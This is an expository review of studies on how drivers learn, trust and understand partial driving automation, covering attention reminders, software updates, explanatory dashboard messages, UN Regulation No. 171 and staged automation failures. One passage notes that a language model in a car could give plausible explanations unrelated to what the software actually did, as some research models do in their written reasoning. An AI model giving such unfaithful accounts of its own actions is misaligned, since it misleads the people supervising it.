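In a simulator experiment published in 2013, the German psychologists Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems studied how drivers' first impressions of adaptive cruise control change with use. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the experiment in full. Three groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the same system, then drove the same 56 kilometres of highway three times within six weeks. They answered questionnaires about the system and their trust in it. They also did a visual task while driving, and the researchers took slower work on it as a sign that a driver expected trouble.

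| Description | Mental model after use | Trust | Pace on the visual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | roughly as described | rose steadily | slowed when a known problem was likely |
| Left out real problems | moved towards the correct group's | fell steadily | slowed only after drivers had met the problem once |
| Added problems that never occurred | moved towards the correct group's | rose from a lower start | slowed less from the second drive on |

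So experience corrected both kinds of mistake. Drivers who had read too little learned about the real problems by encountering them, while those who had read false warnings forgot those warnings because nothing on the road confirmed them. But a driver may forget a true warning in the same way, because she cannot easily tell a limit that does not exist from one that has not come up yet.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues studied drivers on real roads. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 kilometres or three and a half hours. They tended to forget system limits that they had read about but not encountered.

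Their progress followed what psychologists call the power law of learning. In its usual form, the difficulty of a task on the Nth attempt is

difficulty = a × N^(−b)

where a is the difficulty on the first attempt and b sets how fast people learn. If b were 0.5, difficulty would fall by 29% of its starting value between the first drive and the second, but by less than 2% between the ninth and the tenth. The curve describes learning from things that happen on every drive. A rare limit may not come up at all. Suppose one appears at random, on average once in 50,000 miles, and a driver covers 1,000 miles a month with the system on. Her chance of meeting it within six months is 1 − e^(−6,000/50,000), or about 11%.

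If drivers learn from events rather than hours of driving, those who encounter unusual events should learn faster. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* supports this. Drivers who encountered rare events in a simulator understood the system as well after one session as drivers with ordinary exposure did after four.

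A driver learns little from an event if she cannot see what caused it, and she may learn something false if it ends well. In Carney and colleagues' simulator, for example, the cruise control could mistake a slow truck in the next lane of a curved ramp for a vehicle directly ahead, and slow down until the car had passed it. On a real ramp, a driver might feel her car slow as a careful person would on a bend and conclude, with nothing to correct her, that it slows for bends. On the next ramp, with no truck there, the car would take the bend at whatever speed she had set. One of the Delft interviewees reasoned similarly, believing that Autopilot knew which lane would be faster because its choices kept turning out well.

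### Whether one drive is enough

Ford is more optimistic. It says nearly everyone in its pre-launch tests, which The Wall Street Journal described, grasped the critical parts of the system after one drive. Beggiato's learning curve gives this some support, since people learned most during their first contact with the system. The first row of the new owners' scores also gives it some support, since they already got nine in ten questions about the system's functions right.

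The newspaper's account does not specify what Ford counted as critical, so we can't tell how broadly its result applies. A driver can learn in one session which button starts the system, what the warning lights look like and that she must keep watching the road. She is unlikely to learn that the cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles when the car is travelling above 62 miles an hour, unless somebody tells her or she encounters one. A test on the same day also cannot measure what she will remember months later.

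Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her research on situation awareness (people's grasp of what is going on around them), still had difficulties over a much longer period. For *Autonomous driving systems* (2017), she recorded her experiences in a Tesla Model S for six months. She reported that she had trouble forming a mental model of the car, confused one mode with another and did not expect some of the ways modes interacted. This is one person's diary, without a knowledge score, and somebody looking for problems will find more than most owners do. But Endsley had far more relevant expertise than most owners, so inexperience with automation is unlikely to explain her difficulties.

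A newer argument is that better software will reduce the problem. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a driver's mental model comes to match the car's when the car behaves predictably, communicates its intent and follows common driving conventions. The paper discusses Tesla's software and display but does not test drivers' understanding. The argument is reasonable for everyday manoeuvres. If the car merges much as a person would, a driver can often predict it from her own habits. But she will then expect it to behave like a person in the rare situations where it doesn't, and smoother driving gives her fewer chances to discover them.

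### What drivers learned from the attention reminders

Drivers can learn a car's rules very precisely when the car responds to them often. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a study in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, each for a month. At that time, Autopilot measured drivers' attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short while, it showed a reminder. If the driver still did nothing, it escalated to alarms and eventually slowed the car to a stop.

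The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait and how small a nudge was enough. They also spent more time looking away from the road or doing other things around the time of the reminders as the month went on.

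The researchers scored attention and responses to warnings but did not ask drivers to explain the warnings. The drivers' timing still suggests that they understood the warnings fairly well. About half the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so drivers who wanted to stop them had to learn that resting a hand there was not enough. Some drivers used what they had learned to supervise the car less, so a driver can become worse at catching the car's errors even while getting better at predicting one of its actions.

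IIHS's Volvo trials also measured attention. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, IIHS's summary of an early trial, reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the beginning. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups, 29 drivers in all, who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Two groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

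The trainers had stressed the system's benefits to that third group, but its limits to the other two. The third group also drove cars with newer software, and the researchers had recruited its members under a different rule about how much they drove on highways, so the introduction may not explain the group's results.

### When an update changes the car

The software changed because Volvo's dealers updated it during routine maintenance, without a request from the researchers. The paperwork confirmed the updates but contained little detail about the changes. After the June 2017 update, a researcher who knew the cars well noticed on a test drive that the automatic steering now stayed active in places where it used to become inactive, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. Volvo later told Reagan and colleagues that drivers could also steer harder than before without deactivating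 the system.

Suppose a driver has learned from the old version that a firm correction at the wheel switches the steering support off. After the dealer updates her car, the same correction leaves it on. If she then feels the wheel working against her, she may suspect a fault or a gust of wind, because her experience with the old version has led her to believe that the system cannot be steering at that moment. A new owner who had just read an accurate description of the updated system would understand the car's behavior better.

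In this case the researchers had a trained colleague to find the differences, but ordinary drivers have to rely on other sources. Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo surveyed Tesla owners in April and May 2016. *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) reports how these owners found out about updates. Of 109 Autopilot users, 79% read the release notes for the Autopilot update, 74% used online forums and 7% asked the company's staff. About 70% used at least two sources.

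These owners were unusually diligent. Most rated themselves as expert computer users, and Dikmen and Burns recruited them partly through online forums, so the figure for forums is higher than it would be among owners in general. The survey also did not test whether they understood what they read. An update to end-to-end software may be even harder to explain in release notes, because retraining a network can change how a car behaves in many situations without changing any rule an engineer could write down.

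### What happens to trust

In the same survey, owners rated their current and initial trust in Autopilot on a scale from 1 to 5. Current trust averaged 4.02 and initial trust averaged 2.83. Owners gave both ratings in a single questionnaire, so the measured rise depends on their memory of how much they trusted Autopilot at first.

Trust had risen even though the car's actions often puzzled drivers. Of the Autopilot users, 62.4% had experienced at least one unusual or unexpected action. They described 91 such actions, about three quarters of which involved the lanes. Cars swerved, headed for exit ramps or tried to cross into another lane for no apparent reason, in some cases towards oncoming traffic. Almost all the drivers took over, and most switched Autopilot on again afterwards. On average, they rated the risk at 2.74 out of 5, between "not too risky" and "somewhat risky".

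Drivers who had experienced something unexpected trusted Autopilot less than the others did. But they also remembered trusting it less at the start, and the difference between the two groups in how much trust had grown was small enough that it could be due to chance. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper on the same survey, reports that trust increased regardless of experience. Dikmen suggests that wary drivers may have been quicker to count something as a failure, or may have tested the car's limits more. The bad experience may also have affected how they remembered their initial trust. Nearly everyone who answered was still using the system, so the survey mostly missed people who had given up on it after a frightening swerve.

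By contrast, the simulator drivers who had read nothing about the real problems lost trust from one drive to the next and did not regain it. One likely reason is that they met problems more often. They drove a 56-kilometre track only three times, whereas Tesla owners could drive long stretches without incident between surprises. Drivers who had read about the problems beforehand did not lose trust when they occurred, so the surprise may damage trust more than the failure itself.

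Miles without a failure are also weaker evidence of reliability than they feel. If a certain failure happens at random at a constant rate, 6,000 miles without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than one in 2,000 miles. At that rate, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would average six failures a year. She may reasonably trust the car more after six months without a failure, though by less than Carney's owners' confidence in their answers grew.

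### Whether drivers who trust the car understand it better

Among the Tesla owners, those who trusted Autopilot more also rated their own knowledge of how it makes decisions higher, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.26). Trust correlated more strongly with how often they used Autopilot (r = 0.52) and hardly at all with how important they thought it was to know how it makes decisions (r = 0.06). The AAA Foundation's survey showed that self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, and the drivers in that survey who knew more trusted the systems less.

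Studies that follow the same drivers over time show that trust can rise, fall or stay the same as understanding improves. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, drivers who had read about imaginary problems came to understand the system more accurately and trust it more, while those who had read an idealised description also became more accurate but trusted it less. The direction seems to depend on whether the driver first underestimated or overestimated the system. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), 26 people, some of them regular users of adaptive cruise control, met a critical situation in a simulator. Afterwards their mental models were more accurate, but their trust had not changed.

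Beggiato's results suggest that carmakers can tell drivers about every problem without putting them off for long, since even warnings about problems that never occurred lowered trust only at the beginning. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* recommends that cars periodically use the dashboard display to remind drivers of the system's limits, because drivers forget the ones they do not encounter. Carmakers would have to revise these reminders with every update, or drivers would learn limits that are out of date.

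## Experiments in which the car explains itself

Besides reminding drivers of a system's limits, a dashboard could tell them why the car is doing something as it does it. Researchers have tested this with simulators and videos, comparing how people respond to different messages. Some participants were driving, some had to take over on request, and others were only passengers. These roles matter because a message that reassures a passenger may be of little use to a driver who has to catch the car's mistakes.

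### Messages to people who were driving

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues compared spoken messages about automatic braking. They had 64 university students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered and controlled their speed themselves, but the car braked automatically when something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another group heard "Obstacle ahead", a "why" message. A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

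Afterwards, the students rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they felt during the drive, and how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car was. The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, red-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car went over the edge of the road.

Students felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both the action and the reason. Yet the group that heard both drove most safely, going over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for students who heard only "Car is braking". Among students who were not told that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference to their driving. Koo and colleagues conclude that drivers need both kinds of information in critical situations, and that the reason alone may be best when safety is not at stake.

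The safety result is weaker than it looks because the other five measures of driving showed no significant differences, and testing more measures makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. In addition, going over the edge of the road is a steering error, but the messages were about braking. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering as well. This is possible, but the experiment did not test it.

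Koo and colleagues did not measure drivers' understanding. They did not ask the students to say what the car had braked for or to predict when it would brake again. The paper's subtitle nevertheless refers to improving driver understanding, and other researchers have since cited the paper as evidence that a "why" message does so.

Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, studied cars that overrule the driver, the reverse of partial automation. In a simulator, 46 people experienced a car that blocked their attempt to control it or took control away from them, then displayed a text message. Messages that gave the reason for the intervention led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than messages about who had control. But people's opinion of the car's action depended mainly on the driving situation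 and only slightly on the wording.

People also looked at the display more often when the car took control away than when it blocked them. A display can therefore draw the driver's eyes when she may need to look at the road.

### Messages to people who had to take over

In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away from the road until the car sends a takeover request. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) includes in its review a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues that tested whether explaining the request afterwards helps. Forty people drove in a simulator and received three takeover requests, some with more obvious causes than others. The researchers then told half of the drivers the reason for each request.

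People who received explanations felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. They did not accept the system more, and after a takeover caused by roadworks they trusted it less than before. Among people who received no explanations, trust did not change after any of the takeovers.

This loss of trust may have been sensible. Someone who learns that the car cannot handle ordinary roadworks has a good reason to rely on it less, at least near roadworks. But the experiment measured only how well people felt they understood the car, so it cannot show whether they had learned about this limitation.

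Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, showed 225 people takeover requests on their own computer screens. They compared eight ways of presenting information, by sight, sound or both, with a version that presented none. People gave higher ratings when they received information, but abstract information did not improve their objectively measured situation awareness.

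*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study with 64 participants, compared a basic display with an explanatory one in a Level 3 car. The explanatory display did not significantly reduce the time people needed to take over. Explanations could still be useful if they helped people make better decisions after taking over.

### Messages to passengers

Du and colleagues studied whether the timing of an explanation matters. They put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car that handled every situation without help. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes to avoid a stopped truck.

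On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained them within a second afterward, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the fourth, it gave a reason and asked for permission to act, and people answered aloud.

Du and colleagues found that people trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them, and preferred this to a car that gave no explanation. Explaining afterwards did not help, and average trust across the two drives with explanations was no higher than on the drive without any. The researchers found no significant differences in anxiety or mental workload.

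The seven-second warning gave people both a reason and time to prepare. No car in the experiment announced a manoeuvre beforehand without giving a reason, so the extra trust may have come entirely from not being startled. The results suggest this, because people who learned the reason afterwards did not trust the car more. Seven seconds, in which a car covers about 200 metres at 65 miles an hour, is also long enough to look for the obstacle and see that the reason makes sense. The one-second warning in Koo's experiment gave drivers less than 30 metres at that speed.

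The events also differed from drive to drive. The car that explained itself beforehand met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, whereas the car that explained itself afterwards met a stopped police car, a stopped truck and a road hazard. Some of these events may unsettle passengers more than others, whatever the car tells them.

For one of the six items on the trust questionnaire, people rated how predictable the car was. This comes close to measuring understanding, but they did not have to predict anything.

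### When the explanation is wrong

The reasons were correct in all of these experiments, but in *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) deliberately made some of them wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives, seen from inside an autonomous car, with explanations spoken and written on the dashboard. Each person saw nine situations in three versions, with the same driving but different explanations.

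In one situation, the car braked for a pedestrian. The correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave a cyclist as the reason for braking. A third also gave the wrong action, merging right because of a cyclist, although the car was slowing down in its lane. After each video, people rated the car and the explanation from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control in that situation.

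| Response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, even though the driving had not changed. This reaction may be reasonable, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have trouble telling them apart, and one that announces a merge while braking may be about to merge. Confidence fell by about another half a point when carrying out the announced action would have caused an accident.

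The videos probably made the errors unusually easy to notice. Anyone could see that the person in the road was not on a bicycle, and each viewer saw the same scene with three conflicting explanations. Errors in a message such as "moving to a faster lane" are harder to notice, because the driver often cannot tell whether the other lane is faster or whether that was why the car moved. Kaufman and colleagues describe another experiment, on AI systems outside driving, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

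When the car gives a wrong reason for an action, a driver who notices the error may take over even though the car is driving well, while a driver who misses it may go on trusting the car and learn a false rule about it. For example, if the screen shows "passing slower vehicle" when the lane is ending, the driver could conclude that the car pulls out for trucks earlier than it does.

The experimenters knew which explanations were correct because they had scripted the scenes and the messages. A language model in the car could write a new explanation for each situation, but it could also give a plausible reason that had little to do with the car's path, as some research models do in their written reasoning. Researchers would have to compare each explanation with what the software did to tell whether drivers were learning the truth.

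### How many experiments tested understanding

| Experiment | People | Their role | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 | driving, with automatic braking | feelings, ratings of the car, driving performance |
| Dixon and colleagues | 46 | driving a car that could overrule them | understanding, trust, reliance, gaze |
| Körber and colleagues | 40 | taking over on request | trust, acceptance, felt understanding |
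| Colley and colleagues | 225 | responding to takeover requests on a screen | ratings, tested situation awareness |
| *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* | 64 | taking over on request | takeover time, steering stability, ratings |
| Du and colleagues | 32 | passengers in a simulator | trust, preference, anxiety, workload |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 | passengers in videos | comfort, willingness to rely, satisfaction, confidence |

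Of these seven experiments, only Colley's clearly tested what people knew, and it tested their awareness of the situation rather than their understanding of the car's reason. Dixon and colleagues report better understanding, but their abstract doesn't specify whether people rated their own understanding or answered test questions. The other five experiments did not test understanding, and neither did two more from 2016 and 2017 that Du and colleagues review, which measured attitudes such as anxiety, trust and preference.

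All seven experiments took place in simulators or on screens, and none reproduced the job of a driver in a partially automated car, who supervises while the car both steers and controls its speed. Koo's drivers came closest, but they did the steering. In Du's and Kaufman's experiments, the car never drove badly, so people had no errors to catch and greater trust could do no harm.

A better way to test explanations would be to let two groups of drivers use the car for a few hours, one with explanations and one without, then turn the explanations off and ask both groups what the car will do next. If the group that had explanations predicted no better, those drivers had learned little from them that lasted, even if they had enjoyed them. Asking drivers why the car moved would be a poor test because they could repeat the explanation they had just been given.

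Such an experiment could also compare kinds of explanation that these studies did not try. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish two ways of using "if" to explain why a car stopped for pedestrians: "if they had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" and "if the car had not stopped, it would have run them over." The first gives the trigger for the braking, which should help the driver predict when the car will brake. The second gives the purpose of the braking and may be more reassuring.

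### How an explanation can raise trust without raising accuracy

An explanation can accurately give the car's reason for acting and still not help a driver tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose that over several months, a car brakes sharply 20 times when its driver can see no hazard. In 15 cases there is a real hazard, and the other five are false alarms. Each time, the screen shows "Obstacle ahead", which is the car's reason for braking even in the false alarms.

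Bayes' rule gives the effect that the message should have on her judgement:

odds of a real hazard after the message = odds before × P(message | real hazard) / P(message | no hazard)

The odds before the message are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1. The message always appears, whether or not the hazard is real, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. She has learned what the software registered, but she is no better at spotting phantom braking.

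Her trust may still rise. If she used to count every unexplained stop as a fault, she now has a plausible reason for all 20, including the five false alarms. The warning also makes the braking less startling, and a car that explains itself may seem more competent. Some of this extra trust is justified, because she was wrong to count the stops for the 15 real hazards as faults, but she will now also accept the false alarms.

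Now suppose the screen also shows a notice when the software's confidence is low, and that the notice appears in four of the five false alarms and three of the 15 real cases. When the notice appears, the hazard is real in three cases out of seven, or 43%. When it doesn't, the hazard is real in 12 cases out of 13, or 92%. These numbers are invented, and real software may report high confidence when it is wrong, but they show that a useful message has to differ depending on whether the car is right or wrong.

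According to Du and colleagues' review, experiments published in 2013 by Beller and colleagues and by Helldin and colleagues found that people who were shown how uncertain the car was had better situation awareness and knew more about the car's limitations.

### Displays, announcements and requests for confirmation

A car can also inform its driver without words. Tesla's screen, for example, shows the objects that the software has detected. The driver can check this picture against the road, but cannot see from it which object made the car brake. Highlighting that object would show the reason, but it would also give the driver another thing to look at.

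The best way to deliver such information is less clear. In Colley's study, people preferred visual information alone to versions with sound. That preference is easier to satisfy on a computer screen than in a car, where a driver watching the road may miss a purely visual message.

A turn signal announces a lane change to everyone, including the driver, but gives no reason. When a car requests confirmation, it also waits for the driver to agree. Du's passengers gave such requests mixed ratings. On the questionnaire, they trusted the car less when it asked permission than when it explained itself and then acted. They also considered it less intelligent, perhaps because asking made it seem unsure what to do. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they put the one where the car asked permission about level with the one where it explained itself beforehand, and above the one where it explained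 itself afterwards.

These were passengers in a car that could drive without their help. A driver who supervises the car may value a request for approval more, as one Delft interviewee did, because it lets her stop a mistake before it happens. But she still has to judge each proposal rather than approve it by habit.

Researchers could also use the car's requests for approval as a simple test of understanding. The car could propose some sensible lane changes and others that would take the driver past her exit, and researchers could count how often she approves each kind. A driver who understands what the car is about to do, and why, should reject more of the bad ones than one who doesn't.

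### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

Laws now govern some of these design choices. UN Regulation No. 171 sets the conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems", its term for partial automation. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations, lists 61 parties that apply it. The United States is not one of them, so cars sold there with Super Cruise, BlueCruise or Full Self-Driving do not have to meet it.

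The original version of *UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) took effect on 22 September 2024. It had no rules for approving manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. The 01 series of amendments added such rules, and a notice from the United Nations (2025) made them binding from 26 September 2025.

The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) lets a car start a manoeuvre by itself only on a motorway, and not while it allows hands-free driving. The car must tell the driver about the manoeuvre early enough for her to react, and give her an easy way to reject it. If she rejects it, the car may not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. This rule addresses the kind of behaviour that annoyed one Delft interviewee, whose Tesla tried three times to move left on an empty highway.

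The car must also check the driver's attention. It may not start a manoeuvre within seven seconds of telling her to look at the road, and it must first detect that she has looked where the manoeuvre requires. These checks can show that she looked in the right direction, but not that she knows why the car is about to move.

Under the same text, the car needs a justifiable reason for any manoeuvre it starts, such as reaching the destination, following the flow of traffic or safety. The reason must still apply when the car begins to move, so a car that was going to pass a truck should not pull out if the truck has sped up and gone. The manufacturer has to describe the traffic situations in which the car may start manoeuvres, but does so in the documents it prepares for the approval authority.

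The Official Journal of the European Union lists what the car must tell the driver, including whether the system is active, how a manoeuvre is progressing, what the driver needs to do, and any faults or limits the car has detected. The car must also tell the driver about any manoeuvre it intends to make, but the list does not require it to give the reason.

UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), an earlier draft of the same rules, describes the announcement in more detail. The car has to show the intended manoeuvre visually, and the turn signal does not count. For a lane change, the car must add another kind of signal, such as a sound, unless it has established that the driver saw the visual one. The car should give the driver enough notice to "comprehend the manoeuvre and the traffic situation". An arrow pointing into the left lane and a chime could be enough, without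 any mention of the reason for the lane change, such as a slow truck or an approaching exit.

In Koo's terms, that would be a "how" message without a "why", which went with the worst steering in the experiment. The comparison is loose, because Koo's drivers had about a second before the car braked and could not reject the braking. A driver who has several seconds and can refuse is better able to look for the reason herself, though a truck in front of her is easier to spot than a lane that ends beyond the next bend. Carmakers may also tell her more than the regulation requires, as Ford does when BlueCruise 1.5 shows a reason for a lane change.

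The regulation's one question about understanding applies to cars that can start manoeuvres by themselves. While parked, such a car must ask the driver to confirm that she has read and understood the information about the system. It must do this at least once a month, or every three months if it can tell its users apart, but it need not ask a driver who has already answered. A driver can confirm this without having read the information, and according to the draft, neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers understand it.

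GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists proposals from April and May 2026 to revise the existing versions, along with a draft 02 series. It reports that Norway's representative welcomed better monitoring of drivers but had reservations about allowing more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts itself. The concern was that these cars might become too similar to ones that drive themselves.

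## Experiments in which the automation fails

In most of the experiments on explanations, the car drove well. In other experiments, researchers make the automation fail on purpose, then measure how quickly drivers respond and whether they crash. Most of these failures are silent, meaning the car makes an error without warning the driver. The researchers seldom ask drivers to explain what the car did, but their results can show whether misunderstanding a car leads to crashes.

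### A motorcyclist in the car's path

Suryana and colleagues had no vehicle data to compare with the drivers' accounts when they analysed the interviews with Tesla drivers. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence in a driving simulator for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

The 24 participants were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. They drove 1.4 kilometres of two-lane country road at 50 kilometres an hour, a speed they could not change. The nine vehicles ahead were travelling at 40, so the drivers had to keep pulling into the opposite lane to pass them, while avoiding five oncoming vehicles.

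Each person drove the road once without automation and then eight times with it. The automation steered along a path the researchers had recorded. On every automated drive, this path led at one point into the side of a motorcyclist, as if the car had failed to detect the rider. The car gave no warning and would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. The researchers changed the rider's position from drive to drive and added a second motorcyclist who was in no danger. They had told the drivers that the system was still in development and might detect objects falsely, and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

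Four of the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel together. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and corrects it by pushing harder. The other four used traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. The automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque (turning force), equivalent to pushing on the rim with about the weight of a small apple. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again. Of the four systems in IIHS's survey, two likewise kept steering when the driver did and two switched off.

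With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure sooner, used less peak force and had more time left before a collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction times may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They counted a reaction from the moment the driver's force opposed the automation's in shared control, but from the moment control passed to the driver in traded control. The time left before a collision does not depend on this choice, but the evidence that it differed was weaker (p = 0.03). George and colleagues do not report how many drives ended in a crash.

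### Feeling understood by a car on a fixed path

After each automated drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. One was about how well they felt they understood the car's behaviour, and another about how well they felt it had understood their intentions. The researchers then tested whether the ratings were related to what the drivers had done at the wheel. One of their measures was steering conflict:

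conflict = −(driver's torque × automation's torque)

Torque to the left is positive and torque to the right is negative, so the conflict is positive when the driver and the automation push in opposite directions. If the driver applies 1 newton-metre to the left and the automation applies 0.5 to the right, the conflict is 0.5. The researchers ignored torques below 0.2 newton-metres and averaged the conflict over the whole drive. They also measured steering reversals, the number of times per second the wheel changed direction.

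The table shows the results most relevant to understanding and control. A negative slope means that the rating fell as the measure rose. The researchers had predicted a negative slope in all five rows.

| Rating | Measure | Slope | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the vehicle | steering conflict | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| I understood the vehicle | steering reversals | −0.04 | 0.72 |
| The vehicle understood me | steering conflict | −0.34 | 0.001 |
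| The vehicle understood me | number of takeovers | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| I had sufficient control | reaction time | 0.24 | 0.014 |

George and colleagues found no relationship between how well drivers felt they understood the car and either of the measures tested, but with only 24 drivers they could have missed a weak one. Even a strong relationship would not have shown whether the drivers actually understood the car, because nobody asked them to predict its next move or to say why it had steered towards the motorcyclist. The researchers acknowledge that their questions did not test whether drivers' mental models matched the automation.

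Drivers felt less understood when their steering conflicted more with the automation's. Yet the automation had no information about their intentions and never adapted its settings to them. Some participants felt understood because they thought the car had anticipated that they wanted to overtake. It was actually following the recorded path and would have pulled out there anyway. Their explanation fitted what they saw, but it would have proved wrong as soon as they wanted to stay behind a vehicle. George and colleagues conclude that carefully tuning the steering forces may be enough to make drivers feel understood, even if the car does not respond to their intentions.

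George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control. Perhaps drivers who felt in control became complacent. The researchers doubt this, because shared control produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. But complacency could still explain the result, because their statistical model separated the effect of reaction time from the difference between the two modes. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. If either explanation is right, a driver's sense of control would be a poor guide to how early she catches an error.

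The result may also be due to chance, because George and colleagues tested 15 predicted relationships between ratings and behaviour. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003. The link between conflict and feeling understood is still significant at this threshold, but the link between reaction time and control is not.

### What drivers said helped

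At the end of the experiment, the participants wrote down what had made the car easier or harder to understand. They said that gentle torque on the wheel gave them a useful hint of what the car was about to do, and that clear takeovers and growing familiarity with the two modes also helped. Strong torque, needless jerks and erratic paths made the car harder to understand, as did manoeuvres that came earlier or later than they expected.

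These answers suggest that a driver can learn the car's next move through her hands while keeping her eyes on the road. But a light pull to the left, like a turn signal, only shows where the car is going. It may feel the same whether the car is moving into a gap or towards a motorcyclist.

The written answers are better for suggesting what to test next than for ranking causes. Two researchers sorted them into 57 factors and at first agreed on only 38. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. Another measure, Cohen's kappa, was slightly negative, which George and colleagues attribute to the fact that both coders never marked the same factor as absent. The two coders then settled their disagreements by discussion.

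George and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of a method. Their participants were few, young and mostly academic, and their versions of shared and traded control lacked features such as audible warnings. The automation also failed on every drive that used it, so the drivers must soon have learned to expect a failure, whereas a driver on a real road may go months without the car making a dangerous error.

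### Attentive drivers who crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied drivers who had seen few or no errors before the critical one. On a test track in Sweden, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres an hour. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about 60 metres (three seconds) ahead.

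In the first of three experiments, the car braked for an object by itself. Only six of the 30 drivers steered to avoid it, and one was asleep. In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The researchers had used reminders to keep drivers' eyes on the road, and the drivers who crashed were looking at the object, so inattention at the last moment does not explain the crashes.

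Sixty of the 76 drivers had received half an hour of training, in most cases between a day and two weeks earlier. The instructor explained that the system did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Sixteen of these 60 drivers still crashed. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 trained drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

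Drivers who crashed often said they had trusted the car or realised too late that they needed to act. One explained that "it had braked towards the lead car all the time". This driver had seen the car keep its distance from a moving vehicle and concluded that it would also brake for an obstacle. The remark is one of the clearest signs in this research that misunderstanding why the car brakes can contribute to a crash, though the driver made it after the crash, when looking for an explanation.

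After half an hour in a car that had handled every situation it met, some of the trained drivers expected it to handle the next one too, even though they might have passed a test on its limits. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up during the drive may have overridden the training. But they do not report testing what each driver remembered, so some may have forgotten what they were taught.

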